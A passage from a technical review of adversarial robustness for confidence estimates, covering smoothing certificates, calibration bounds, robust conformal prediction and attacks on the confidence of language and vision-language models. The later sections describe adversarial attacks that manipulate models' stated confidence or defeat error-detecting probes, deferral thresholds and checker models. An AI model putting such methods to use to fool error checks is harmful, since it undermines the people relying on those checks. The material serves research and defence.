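The certificate does not prevent an attacker from making the system abstain. The system abstains when the two leading labels have similar vote counts, because it then can't determine from the samples which label has the larger true share. An attacker can move an image to a point just inside its radius, where the true shares are almost tied, and the system will usually abstain. Abstentions are uncommon on ordinary images. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

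The bound also applies only to the vote, so the certified label can be wrong. If the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a husky photograph "wolf", the certificate guarantees that the prediction will still be "wolf" after any change smaller than 0.58. A vote share of 0.99, like a softmax score of 0.99, doesn't mean the label has a 99% chance of being right.

### Bounds on average confidence

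A vote discards the base classifier's confidence. If 95% of the noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is large, even if the network is only 51% confident about each one. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) compared certified radius with softmax confidence for Cohen and colleagues' networks and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet images had a large radius and low confidence, and some CIFAR-10 images had high confidence and a small radius.

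An alternative is to average the softmax scores of the noisy copies. The simplest bound on this average uses the same formula, with the mean score e in place of the vote share. After a change of size r, the mean is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − r/σ). The worst case for this bound is a network that gives the class a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other.

That worst case is often impossible given the scores the system has already seen. Suppose every noisy copy has a score of exactly 0.55. The simple bound keeps the mean above one half only for changes smaller than 0.13σ. But Gaussian noise reaches every point of the input space, so if all possible noisy copies have a score of 0.55, the network gives that score almost everywhere, and no attack can lower the mean. Kumar and colleagues therefore use the whole distribution of scores:

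1. Choose a series of score levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n.
2. For each level, estimate the share p_j of noisy copies with a score of at least s_j.
3. Apply the vote formula to each share, since "the score is at least s_j" is a yes-or-no vote.
4. Add up the results, each weighted by the gap between its level and the one below:

s₁ × Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) + Σ_{j≥2} (s_j − s_{j−1}) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − r/σ).

For example, suppose half the noisy copies have a score of 0.7 and the other half have 0.9, so that the mean is 0.8. For a change of r = σ, the simple bound is 0.44, too low to guarantee the label. With the full distribution, all copies score at least 0.7, and half score at least 0.9. The bound is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × Φ(0 − 1), or 0.73. (This ignores sampling error. With 100,000 copies, each share is accurate to about 0.6 percentage points, at a 0.1% risk of error.)

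In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distribution method certified significantly more images than the simple one. The same formulas with plus signs give upper bounds, so the method limits overconfidence attacks as well as underconfidence attacks. The bounds apply to the network's average confidence over noisy copies of an image, not to its confidence on the image itself. Kumar and colleagues also note that their method doesn't guarantee calibration. A network that is 90% confident but 60% accurate can still have tight, valid bounds on its confidence.

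### Bounds on calibration over a data set

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) derives limits on how badly calibrated a set of predictions could become, which limits on individual scores do not directly show. Its calibration limits apply to predictions whose labels have a certificate. An attacker can change the confidence of these predictions but not whether they are right, and the confidence of prediction i stays between a lower bound l_i and an upper bound u_i.

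They first consider the Brier score, in a version that averages (c_i − z_i)² over the predictions. Here z_i is the confidence, and c_i is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Each term depends on a single prediction, so an attacker does the most damage by moving every correct prediction to its lower bound and every wrong one to its upper bound. The largest possible Brier score over N predictions is therefore

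(1/N) × [Σ_correct (1 − l_i)² + Σ_wrong u_i²].

Suppose nine of ten predictions are correct, all ten have a confidence of 0.9, and an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.8 and 0.95. The Brier score is 0.09 before the attack and at most 0.126 after it.

The ECE is harder to bound because it compares averages within bins, where opposite errors can cancel. For example, suppose the bins have width 0.1 and an attacker can move the confidence of one correct prediction between 0.72 and 0.90, and that of one wrong prediction between 0.72 and 0.78. The Brier score is worst when the confidences are 0.72 and 0.78, respectively. Both fall in the same bin, with a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE is 0.25. Raising the correct prediction's confidence to 0.80 instead moves it to the next bin and increases the ECE to (0.20 + 0.78)/2 = 0.49.

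Finding the worst ECE therefore means choosing a bin for every prediction as well as a confidence within it. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that combines yes-or-no choices with continuous ones, and solve it approximately. The solver finishes within minutes and finds ECE values up to about 0.2 higher than gradient ascent does. But it may miss the true maximum, so its answer is an estimate of the worst case, not a guarantee.

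A guaranteed upper bound on the ECE is easy to compute if it doesn't have to be tight. Binning never increases the average gap between confidence and correctness, so the ECE is at most the average over all predictions of 1 − l_i for correct ones and u_i for wrong ones. In the two-prediction example, this bound is 0.53. The ECE also can't exceed the square root of the Brier score, so a certified Brier score of 0.25 guarantees an ECE of at most 0.50.

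The table shows the approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10 for smoothed networks with three kinds of training. The baseline is adversarial training adapted to smoothing. The other two add ten passes of fine-tuning on images altered to raise either the Brier score or the ECE. Each figure is the lowest among models whose certified accuracy is within three percentage points of the highest.

| | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
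|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
| Worst ECE, adversarial training | 10.9% | 27.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Worst ECE, fine-tuned on Brier attacks | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.3% | 52.1% |
| Worst ECE, fine-tuned on ECE attacks | 10.1% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 47.1% |

Fine-tuning makes little difference at small radii but a clear difference at large radii, where it also lowers the worst-case Brier score (from 0.36 to 0.25 at a radius of 1.00). On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1% to 2%.

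Even the best of these models could have an ECE of about 41% under changes of size 0.5. A real attack might not achieve this, because the calculation assumes the worst possible network for each image. But the figures are optimistic in leaving out predictions without a certificate at the given radius, since an attacker can change the labels of some of those as well as their confidence.

### Why attacks break conformal prediction sets

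Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. Instead of a single label, the system returns a prediction set of every label whose conformal p-value is above a chosen error level α. Equivalently, it computes a threshold q from the calibration scores and includes every label with a nonconformity score of at most q. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.10, q is the 900th smallest calibration score. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true label, is at least 90% on average.

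An attack changes the new input but not the calibration examples, so the true label's score rises while the threshold q stays the same. Suppose the score is one minus the softmax probability, and an attack can raise it by 0.2. The prediction set can then exclude the true label of any input where that label's original score was between q − 0.2 and q. If 25% of inputs are in that range, coverage can fall from 90% to 65%.

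A limit on how far the score can move repairs the guarantee. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can change any label's score by more than M. The system subtracts M from every score it computes for the new input and keeps the old threshold:

1. Before the attack, the true label's score was at most q in at least 90% of cases.
2. In those cases, its score after the attack is at most q + M.
3. Subtracting M brings the score back to q or below, so the label is in the set.

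Coverage is again at least 90% for any attack within the perturbation budget. However, the discount also applies to wrong labels, so the sets grow.

The same limit applies to p-values and therefore to credibility. If a label's score was s before the attack, its p-value after the attack lies between the share of calibration scores that are at least s + M and the share that are at least s − M. For example, suppose s = 0.30, M = 0.10, and 420 of 750 calibration scores are at least 0.40, 500 are at least 0.30, and 570 are at least 0.20. The p-value was 0.67 before the attack and must be between 0.56 and 0.76 after it. Credibility is the largest p-value, so it lies between the largest of the labels' lower limits and the largest of their upper limits. The second-largest lower and upper limits bound conformal confidence in the same way.

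This range is narrow only if few calibration scores lie close to s. An accurate network gives most calibration examples a softmax score near zero, so even a small M may cover most of them. If 90% of the calibration scores are below 0.10 and M = 0.10, a label with a score of 0.05 can have a p-value anywhere from less than 0.10 to 1. A tight certificate for the softmax score can therefore yield a useless one for credibility.

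### Five ways to make the sets robust

The methods differ mainly in how they find M. Gendler and colleagues proposed the first method in 2022. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes it as averaging the nonconformity score over noisy copies of the input, then applying Φ⁻¹. On this scale, an L2 change of size ε can't move the score by more than ε/σ, so M = ε/σ. This is Kumar and colleagues' simple bound in another form. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, M is 0.5, which can move an average score from 0.50 to 0.69. The proof assumes that the average is exact, but Gendler and colleagues estimated it from samples without correcting for the error.

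Yan and colleagues added that correction in 2024 and adjusted the threshold to account for the chance that an estimate fails, which made the guarantee valid for a real system. They also used extra held-out data to transform the scores and make the sets smaller. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that both methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies per input to return acceptably small sets. A later method based on quantiles of the scores needs only about 200.

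Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by using a network designed to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that an input change of size ε changes the output by at most ε. Their nonconformity score is one minus a sigmoid of the label's logit, with temperature T. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/(4T), so the perturbation changes the score by at most M = ε/(4T). This method takes one pass through the network.

On ImageNet, with an L2 budget of 0.02 and a target coverage of 90%, the method's sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average, and coverage was 97.4%. A smoothing method with 1,024 noisy copies returned all 1,000 labels for every image and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the first method. A set of 111 labels is still too large for most purposes, and the budget is tiny, since a change of 0.02 can alter a single colour value by only about five brightness steps if pixel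 values range from 0 to 1. The first method also requires a specially designed network, because current methods for finding L in ordinary networks give very loose values.

Someone who needs small prediction sets can leave them unchanged and use the same M to bound how far coverage could fall. Massena and colleagues count how many held-out images would keep the true label in the set even if that label's score rose by M, then correct for sample size. The resulting lower bound on coverage holds for all perturbation budgets at once. They also found a subtle mistake in an earlier bound of this kind by Gendler and colleagues, which they avoid by keeping the held-out images separate from the calibration set.

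Zargarbashi and colleagues bound the coverage instead of the scores. They add noise once to each calibration example and once to the new input. If coverage is 1 − α′ without an attack, a perturbation of size r can't reduce it below Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ), so the system can guarantee a target coverage under attack by calibrating for a higher one. For 90% coverage under attack, it must calibrate for 96.3% when r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, and for 98.9% when r = σ.

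On ImageNet, the single-sample method gave sets about as large as those from the quantile method with 64 to 128 noisy copies. It processed 5,000 images with a large vision transformer in under three minutes, while the quantile method took almost six hours with 128 copies. On CIFAR-10, the single-sample method gave smaller sets than Massena and colleagues' method at small budgets, but its stronger network, a vision transformer, may explain part of the difference.

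The guarantee is weaker in that it holds on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. A system must therefore draw fresh noise after it receives the input. The sets also vary more from one run to the next.

Instead of computing a worst case, Qian and Xing attack the calibration examples too, which raises the threshold. If the calibration and test attacks are the same, the examples are exchangeable again, so the ordinary coverage guarantee holds again. For attacks of different strengths, they prove that coverage stays within a chosen tolerance of the target over a range of test strengths, provided the perturbations are small and smoothness assumptions hold. A stronger calibration attack moves this range towards stronger test attacks. Their experiments, with a target of 90% and a tolerance of two percentage points, confirmed this pattern.

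The experiments used only FGSM, a single-step gradient attack, for both calibration and testing. PGD or an attack designed for the system could raise the scores further and reduce coverage below the intended range. The approach is therefore best suited to a known, repeatable kind of perturbation.

| Method | Guarantee | Passes per test image | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues | L2, valid only if the sampled averages are exact | about 10,000 | acceptable only with many passes |
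| Yan and colleagues | L2, sampling error included | about 10,000 | acceptable only with many passes |
| Massena and colleagues | L2, no sampling involved | 1 | 111 of 1,000 ImageNet labels at a budget of 0.02 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | L2 or other norms, on average over the noise | 1 | similar to a quantile method with 64–128 passes |
| Qian and Xing | near the target, for attacks like the calibration attack | 1 | much smaller after adversarial training |

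### Attacks that make the sets larger

A prediction set that contains every label has perfect coverage and no practical use, so an attacker can do damage without removing the true label. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack for this purpose. The attacker doesn't know the defender's threshold, so the attack uses the true label's logit f_y as a substitute and maximises

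Σ_k 1/(1 + e^(−(f_k − f_y)/T)),

where f_k is the logit of class k. Each term is a smooth count, close to 1 if class k scores well above the true label and close to 0 if it scores well below. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 for a correct prediction and T = 1, the sum is 0.64. If an attack compresses the logits to 3.2, 3 and 2.8, it rises to 1.35. The true label still leads, but any threshold low enough to include it is now likely to include the others as well.

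The table gives the average set size on CIFAR-10 for five training methods, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a target coverage of 90%. MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified examples. The last row is Bao and colleagues' defence, which trains the network on their attack and penalises large sets.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Set-size attack |
|---|---|---|---|
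| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.06 | 7.29 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.46 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| Set-size attack | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration and test images in the same way, so coverage stayed between 88% and 91% throughout and the only damage was larger prediction sets. The new attack enlarged the sets little more than PGD did, and on the network trained against the new attack, PGD enlarged them slightly more. Bao and colleagues' defence kept the sets smallest on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the attack still enlarged its average set from 8.4 to 32.1 labels, almost the same as for TRADES (32.3).

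A bound on the score also limits this kind of attack. If a system subtracts M from each score, an attacker can lower a wrong label's score by at most another M, so the attacked set can contain only labels whose original score was at most q + 2M. Counting those labels on clean images gives a certified maximum set size. The defender's allowance accounts for half of the 2M, so a loose bound makes the sets large even without an attack.

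### Larger budgets, other norms and changes of meaning

Every certificate holds only for perturbations within its budget. For the vote with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.91 at a distance of 0.25, 0.50 at 0.58, and 0.25 at 0.75, where an attack might succeed. But the lack of a certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the real network is usually less fragile than the worst one with the same vote share.

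The choice of norm matters just as much. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only L2 balls, and that researchers have extended smoothing to other shapes. An L2 radius implies only a small L-infinity radius. On a CIFAR image, an L2 radius of 0.58 covers every perturbation that changes each value by at most 2.7/255. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of 1.74, but smoothing with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples can certify at most 0.95. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the same budget allows an L2 change of 12.2. Certifying that would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range, which is too much noise for any classifier to recognise the photograph.

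In preliminary tests on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing report that Gendler and colleagues' method lost its intended coverage under an L-infinity attack of 8/255. This may be because the method's guarantee is for L2 changes, and an attack of that size can fall outside it.

Rotating a photograph, dimming it or putting a sticker on it can produce an L2 change far larger than any certified radius, even if a person would hardly care about the difference. The conformal guarantees also require the clean inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. If a camera starts to work in fog, coverage may fall without any attack, and subtracting M won't necessarily restore it.

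Finally, a certificate doesn't account for changes within the budget that alter what the image shows, as when a few strokes turn a 4 into a 9. Robust conformal sets have the same problem, because their coverage guarantee applies to the original image's label, which may no longer be right for the perturbed image.

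## How stable is the confidence of language models and vision-language models?

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of classes, so one softmax scores every possible prediction. Language models and vision-language models write their answers as free text, and vision-language models also take images as input. Neither has a built-in confidence score for the whole answer, so researchers use several substitutes. The same small change to the input can affect these scores very differently.

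### Where the confidence comes from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a softmax over the whole vocabulary gives every token a probability of coming next. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.68, their product. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so systems often average the logarithms of the token probabilities and convert the result back to a probability, which here gives 0.88 per token. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, note that such scores mainly measure confidence in the wording. If a model splits its probability between "car" and "automobile", each answer gets a low score even though the model strongly favours their shared meaning.

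Many commercial services return only text, so users can't see the token probabilities. They can ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage, but that percentage is also generated text and may not match the probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence can be better calibrated than estimates from repeated sampling, at least in language models trained on human feedback. For questions about pictures, earlier work cited in *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) found that stated confidence was far too high.

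Another method is to ask the same question several times, sampling tokens with some randomness or changing the input slightly, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers agree, the score is 0.8. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but ten answers take ten times as much computation as one.

A system with access to the model's internal activations can use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from those activations whether the model's answer is right. Some probes use the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and others use those at the end of the answer.

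All these scores depend on the parameters that produced the answer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, argue that the scores therefore inherit the model's biases. A model that consistently mistakes one object for another may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

### Why word changes need a similarity test

An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 but can't change a word by such a small amount. The number of altered letters doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed, because adding "not" to a question inserts only three letters and can reverse the correct answer, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

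Researchers therefore use a similarity test in place of a norm. If X is the original text and X′ the altered one, the attacker may use X′ only if

Sim(X, X′) > τ,

where Sim is a measure of how close the two meanings are and τ is a chosen threshold. Usually another neural network computes the similarity, and it can make mistakes. Two sentences that differ only in "can" and "can't" share almost all their words, so a poor similarity measure may pass them as equivalent. A changed answer after a text attack is therefore weaker evidence of a model error than a changed label after a faint change to an image.

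### Typos, synonyms and stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far such changes can lower a stated percentage. They mainly attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, using 200 questions from each of three sets: MedMCQA (medical exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning). The attacks used synonyms, typos, or a mixture of synonyms, swapped words and deleted words to search for versions with lower stated confidence.

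The effect depended on how the model had to answer. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA with synonym changes:

| Form of the answer | Stated confidence before | After | Questions with lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and percentage only | 96.3% | 95.6% | 14.0% |
| Reasoning first | 94.7% | 93.7% | 13.5% |
| A percentage for each reasoning step | 85.2% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Reasoning first, averaged over several samples | 95.2% | 90.4% | 52.5% |

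Across both models, all question sets and all forms of answer, synonym changes lowered the stated confidence on 29.3% of questions, by an average of 18.5 percentage points on those questions. The mixed word changes lowered it on 42.5% of questions, with an average drop of 17.6 points. The largest effect came from typos when GPT-3.5 gave a percentage for each step on StrategyQA, where they lowered confidence on 84.5% of questions, by an average of 35.8 points. In smaller tests of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the average drop over all questions was between 4.2 and 6.6 points.

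The answers often changed too. Substituting synonyms changed 22.2% of the originally correct answers and 34.9% of the wrong ones, and the mixed word changes altered 42.0% of the correct answers and 74.0% of the wrong ones. But some of this instability has little to do with the attack. As a control, Obadinma and Zhu added 20 random words related to confidence to the system prompt. Llama changed 45.2% of its correct answers, although its average stated confidence fell by only 0.3 points. GPT-3.5 changed 5.9% of its correct answers. A phrase optimised to lower confidence reduced the average by 10.3 points for Llama and 1.6 for GPT-3.5, though the effect varied widely between settings.

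Stated confidence was often stable when it should have fallen. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions, starting with the most important, and the average confidence changed by less than 15% even when most of the question was gone. The answers changed more often as more words were removed. On a standard set of sentences altered to cause errors, stated confidence fell by at most 5%, although such alterations do reduce accuracy. An ordinary attack on the answer can therefore cause a mistake while barely lowering the stated confidence.

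The defences worked poorly against the optimised phrases. One defence rephrases the prompt before the model sees it, and another, SmoothLLM, uses randomly altered copies of the prompt. Neither reliably restored the original score. On Llama, rephrasing changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of prompts that contained no attack, and SmoothLLM changed it on 72% to 100%. Two filters for detecting suspicious prompts usually let most successful attacks through. Obadinma and Zhu did not test these defences against the typo and synonym attacks, and they studied only attacks that lower confidence.

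### Using stated confidence to find errors

An attacker who sees only a model's answers gets little feedback, because most changes to the input leave the answer the same, and the attacker can't tell whether they have brought the model closer to a mistake. Formento and colleagues showed that an attacker can get this feedback by asking the model for its confidence, since a falling score suggests that the search is going in the right direction.

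Formento and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on three classification tasks: film review sentiment, news topic, and StrategyQA. The models expressed their confidence in words from "lowest" to "highest", and the researchers converted several replies into an estimated probability for each class. Compared with the best earlier attack that used only the predicted label, their attack caused more misclassifications with fewer queries and kept the altered text closer in meaning to the original.

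A confidence score can help an attacker even if it is poorly calibrated. If a model's reported confidence falls from 95% to 85% when it should fall from 70% to 55%, the attacker can still use the drop. A service could withhold the score, but honest users would then lose the information too.

### Reversing confidence while the answer stays the same

ACE and the calibration attacks changed an image classifier's confidence without changing its label. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to complete written answers in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They altered only the picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and required the model's answer to stay the same, character for character. The change is about as noticeable as cropping two pixels and resizing the picture, though close inspection can reveal it in some images.

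They attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The questions came from three benchmarks. Those in GQA and VQAv2 cover many aspects of a picture, and those in POPE are about whether a particular object is present. For each model and benchmark, they chose 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. They excluded the 41 cases out of 12,000 in which the answer changed.

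The attack lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured seven scores, including token probability, several probes and a stability score. The table gives the range of median AUROCs over the three benchmarks. The last column covers only two probes, because the attacker in that setting needs separate data to decide what counts as a high score.

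| Model | No attack | Attacker knows which answers are correct | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.724–0.797 | 0.000–0.016 | 0.291–0.391 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.780–0.795 | 0.000–0.039 | 0.287–0.367 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.745–0.828 | 0.000–0.020 | 0.304–0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.733–0.774 | 0.008–0.086 | 0.362–0.435 |

When the attacker knew the correct answers, the median AUROC fell from 0.72–0.83 to 0.09 or below in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Wrong answers then almost always had higher confidence scores than correct ones.

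An attacker who doesn't know the correct answers can use the model's original confidence to guess which answers are correct, then lower high scores and raise low ones. For individual probes, this gave AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.46. The attack works better when the original score is more informative. For example, exactly reversing the order of a score with an AUROC of 0.80 gives an AUROC of 0.20.

Of the 84 combinations of score, model and benchmark, only one stayed above 0.5 when the attacker knew the correct answers. It was a probe designed to take the answer into account, used with Molmo on POPE. Its AUROC of 0.520 comes from two kinds of pairs, those in which the correct and wrong predictions have the same answer text and those in which the texts differ. Because POPE's answers are "yes" or "no", 52.5% of the pairs had the same text. The AUROC was 0.567 for those pairs and 0.467 for the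 rest, which gives

0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 ≈ 0.520.

This is hardly a success for the probe. The uncertainty range includes 0.5, and the AUROC was only 0.671 without an attack.

### How much can change behind the same words?

Keeping the answer the same fixes only which token is most probable at each step. The attack could lower that token's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, for example, without changing the text. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore also limited how far the full set of token probabilities could move, measured by KL divergence in nats. A limit of 0.2 nats would let the probability of the more likely of two options fall from 0.95 to about 0.70.

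With that limit, an average of 62% of the attack's effect on one probe remained, and the probe's AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all 12 cases. With a limit of 0.05, the AUROC recovered to between 0.49 and 0.70 for three of the models but stayed between 0.16 and 0.30 for Gemma. Part of the attack therefore works by changing the probabilities the model assigns to words, but on Gemma most of the effect remains even when those probabilities can barely change. These tests used only 100 to 150 questions per combination.

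Longer answers gave some models more protection. When the answers were typically dozens of tokens long and all different, two probes fell only from 0.62–0.70 to 0.58–0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA, but the same probes fell to 0.38–0.43 on Gemma and Molmo. Neither model size nor answer length explained the difference. Token probability failed on all four models, although it had been only slightly informative to begin with.

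### A stability score, trained probes and a second model

One of the seven scores, CCPS, estimates confidence by disturbing the model's internal activations and measuring how stable the answer remains. Without an attack, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. Under attack, it was 0.07 or below in every case, so wrong answers almost always looked more stable than correct ones. As with the image detectors that measured reactions to noise, the attacker could optimise the picture against the stability test itself.

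Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained probes to resist the attack, by penalising changes in their output between clean and attacked images. Probes that resisted the attack better were less informative on clean images. For Gemma on POPE, the probe with the lightest penalty had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack, while the probe with the heaviest penalty had 0.629 and 0.385. The highest AUROC under attack for any model was 0.536. The training changed only the probes, so the experiments do not show whether adversarial training of the whole model would do better.

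A second, independently trained model can also check whether an answer is right. In the next table, the attacker always has full access to the model that writes the answer, but its access to the model that checks it varies. The figures are averages over 12 pairs of models.

| Attacker's access to the checking model | AUROC of the checking model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| No access | 0.571 |
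| Can see whether it accepts an answer | 0.601 |
| Can see its numerical score | 0.480 |
| Full access | 0.287 |

The checker helped most when the attacker had no access to it. On the same attacked images, the answering model's own scores had an AUROC of about 0.05. But before any attack, the checkers were less informative than most internal scores, and two of the 12 were no better than guessing. When the attacker had full access, the average AUROC was 0.223 for the nine pairs on which the researchers could compute exact gradients.

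### Worse than accepting every answer

The attack can make a deferral rule accept wrong answers that it would otherwise reject. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold on a combined score so that it accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images, then kept the threshold fixed. In the worst case, InternVL on POPE, the attack switched 84.8% of all the wrong answers from rejected to accepted.

That test used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The next table adjusts the POPE results to each model's usual error rate and gives the accuracy of the accepted answers. The attacker knows which answers are correct. The attack targets token probability in the fourth column, which affects the combined score only indirectly, and targets the combined score itself in the last column.

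| Model | Accept everything | Threshold, no attack | Threshold, indirect attack | Threshold, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 87.8% | 96.4% | 72.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.5% | 96.9% | 90.9% | 43.7% |

Across the three benchmarks, applying the threshold was worse than accepting every answer in eight of 12 cases under the indirect attack and in all 12 under the direct attack. An attacker who didn't know the correct answers would do less damage.

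### What the attacker needs

These attacks require full access to the answering model, control of the image and a separate search for each image. The perturbations barely transferred between models. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked token probability, its AUROC fell by 0.44 to 0.76 on the model used to design the image, but by at most 0.05 on any other model. A single perturbation applied to every image did about as little damage as random noise. The threat is therefore greatest for systems built on open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

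JPEG compression reduced the range over which an attacker could move one probe's score by 24% to 62%, but it also changed 3% to 36% of the model's answers. The tests didn't include an attack designed for the compression. Randomized smoothing appeared to work until the attack was adapted to it. With noise of σ = 0.16, a smoothed probe for LLaVA on GQA had an AUROC of 0.784 under the original attack and 0.200 under the adaptive one. This doesn't contradict the guarantees for smoothing, because an attack budget of 8/255 allows much larger L2 changes than smoothing with that much noise can certify.

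Khanmohammadi and colleagues excluded stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers from their main results. In one comparison on Gemma, both had AUROCs of about 0.55 even on clean images, so an attack had little information to destroy.

### Ordinary noise and rephrasing

Stated confidence may react too little to changes in the input even when no attacker has chosen them to cause wrong answers. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* describes a 2025 test of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with noise, blur or JPEG compression. As the pictures got worse, calibration error rose and the models remained overconfident. Calibration was better where models refused to answer more often.

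A model's stated confidence may also depend only weakly on the reasoning that precedes it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of that reasoning in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. In roughly 64% to 73% of cases, the model's stated confidence in what it had seen barely changed. After training meant to improve calibration, that share rose to 70% to 79%.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state separate confidences for what it sees and how it reasons. During training, it compares the model's outputs for an original and a perturbed picture to measure how much the answer depends on the image. If the answer stays the same after the relevant part of the picture has disappeared, the model may be guessing from the wording of the question, so stability in that case is a reason to be suspicious of the answer.

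Rephrasing the prompt has a modest effect on stated confidence, on average. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score of 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded and 0.913 when the request for a confidence level was reworded. The wording of the confidence request therefore seems to matter more than the wording of the answer request. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent.

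*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open models did, though irrelevant padding had little effect on its accuracy. These tests measured accuracy, not confidence, and the attacks on confidence described above were tested on older or much smaller models. It is therefore still uncertain how far an attacker could move the confidence of today's largest models.

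Uncertainty can also rise, as it should, when a manipulated prompt causes errors. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) manipulated prompts to make models, including GPT-4o, give false answers to factual questions. One of the manipulations consistently produced the highest uncertainty, measured by token probabilities, so a threshold on uncertainty might have caught some of the errors. However, the manipulation was not designed to keep uncertainty low.

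Zhang and colleagues provide clearer evidence that small perturbations can be useful. In their task, a model reads an instruction and finds the object it describes in a picture, as a robot must before picking something up. They ran each model on three or five perturbed copies of the input and used the agreement among its answers as a score. They also tested an external score based on how often the model had been right on similar labelled examples. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve on two test sets, where higher is better.

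| Method | Molmo, set A | Molmo, set B | Qwen2.5-VL, set A | Qwen2.5-VL, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty score | 69.5% | 41.5% | 80.0% | 62.2% |
| Agreement among three copies | 78.8% | 55.7% | 87.9% | 74.6% |
| Agreement among five copies | 82.5% | 59.7% | 89.9% | 76.6% |
| External score | 80.9% | 57.2% | 86.0% | 71.6% |
| External score and five copies | 88.3% | 70.4% | 92.3% | 81.8% |

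Agreement and the external score worked best together, probably because they detect different errors. Comparing the model's answers on copies of an input can reveal an answer that depends on small details, while the external score uses labelled examples and can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Zhang and colleagues tested neither score against an attacker, who could look for a picture for which the model gives the same wrong answer on every copy.
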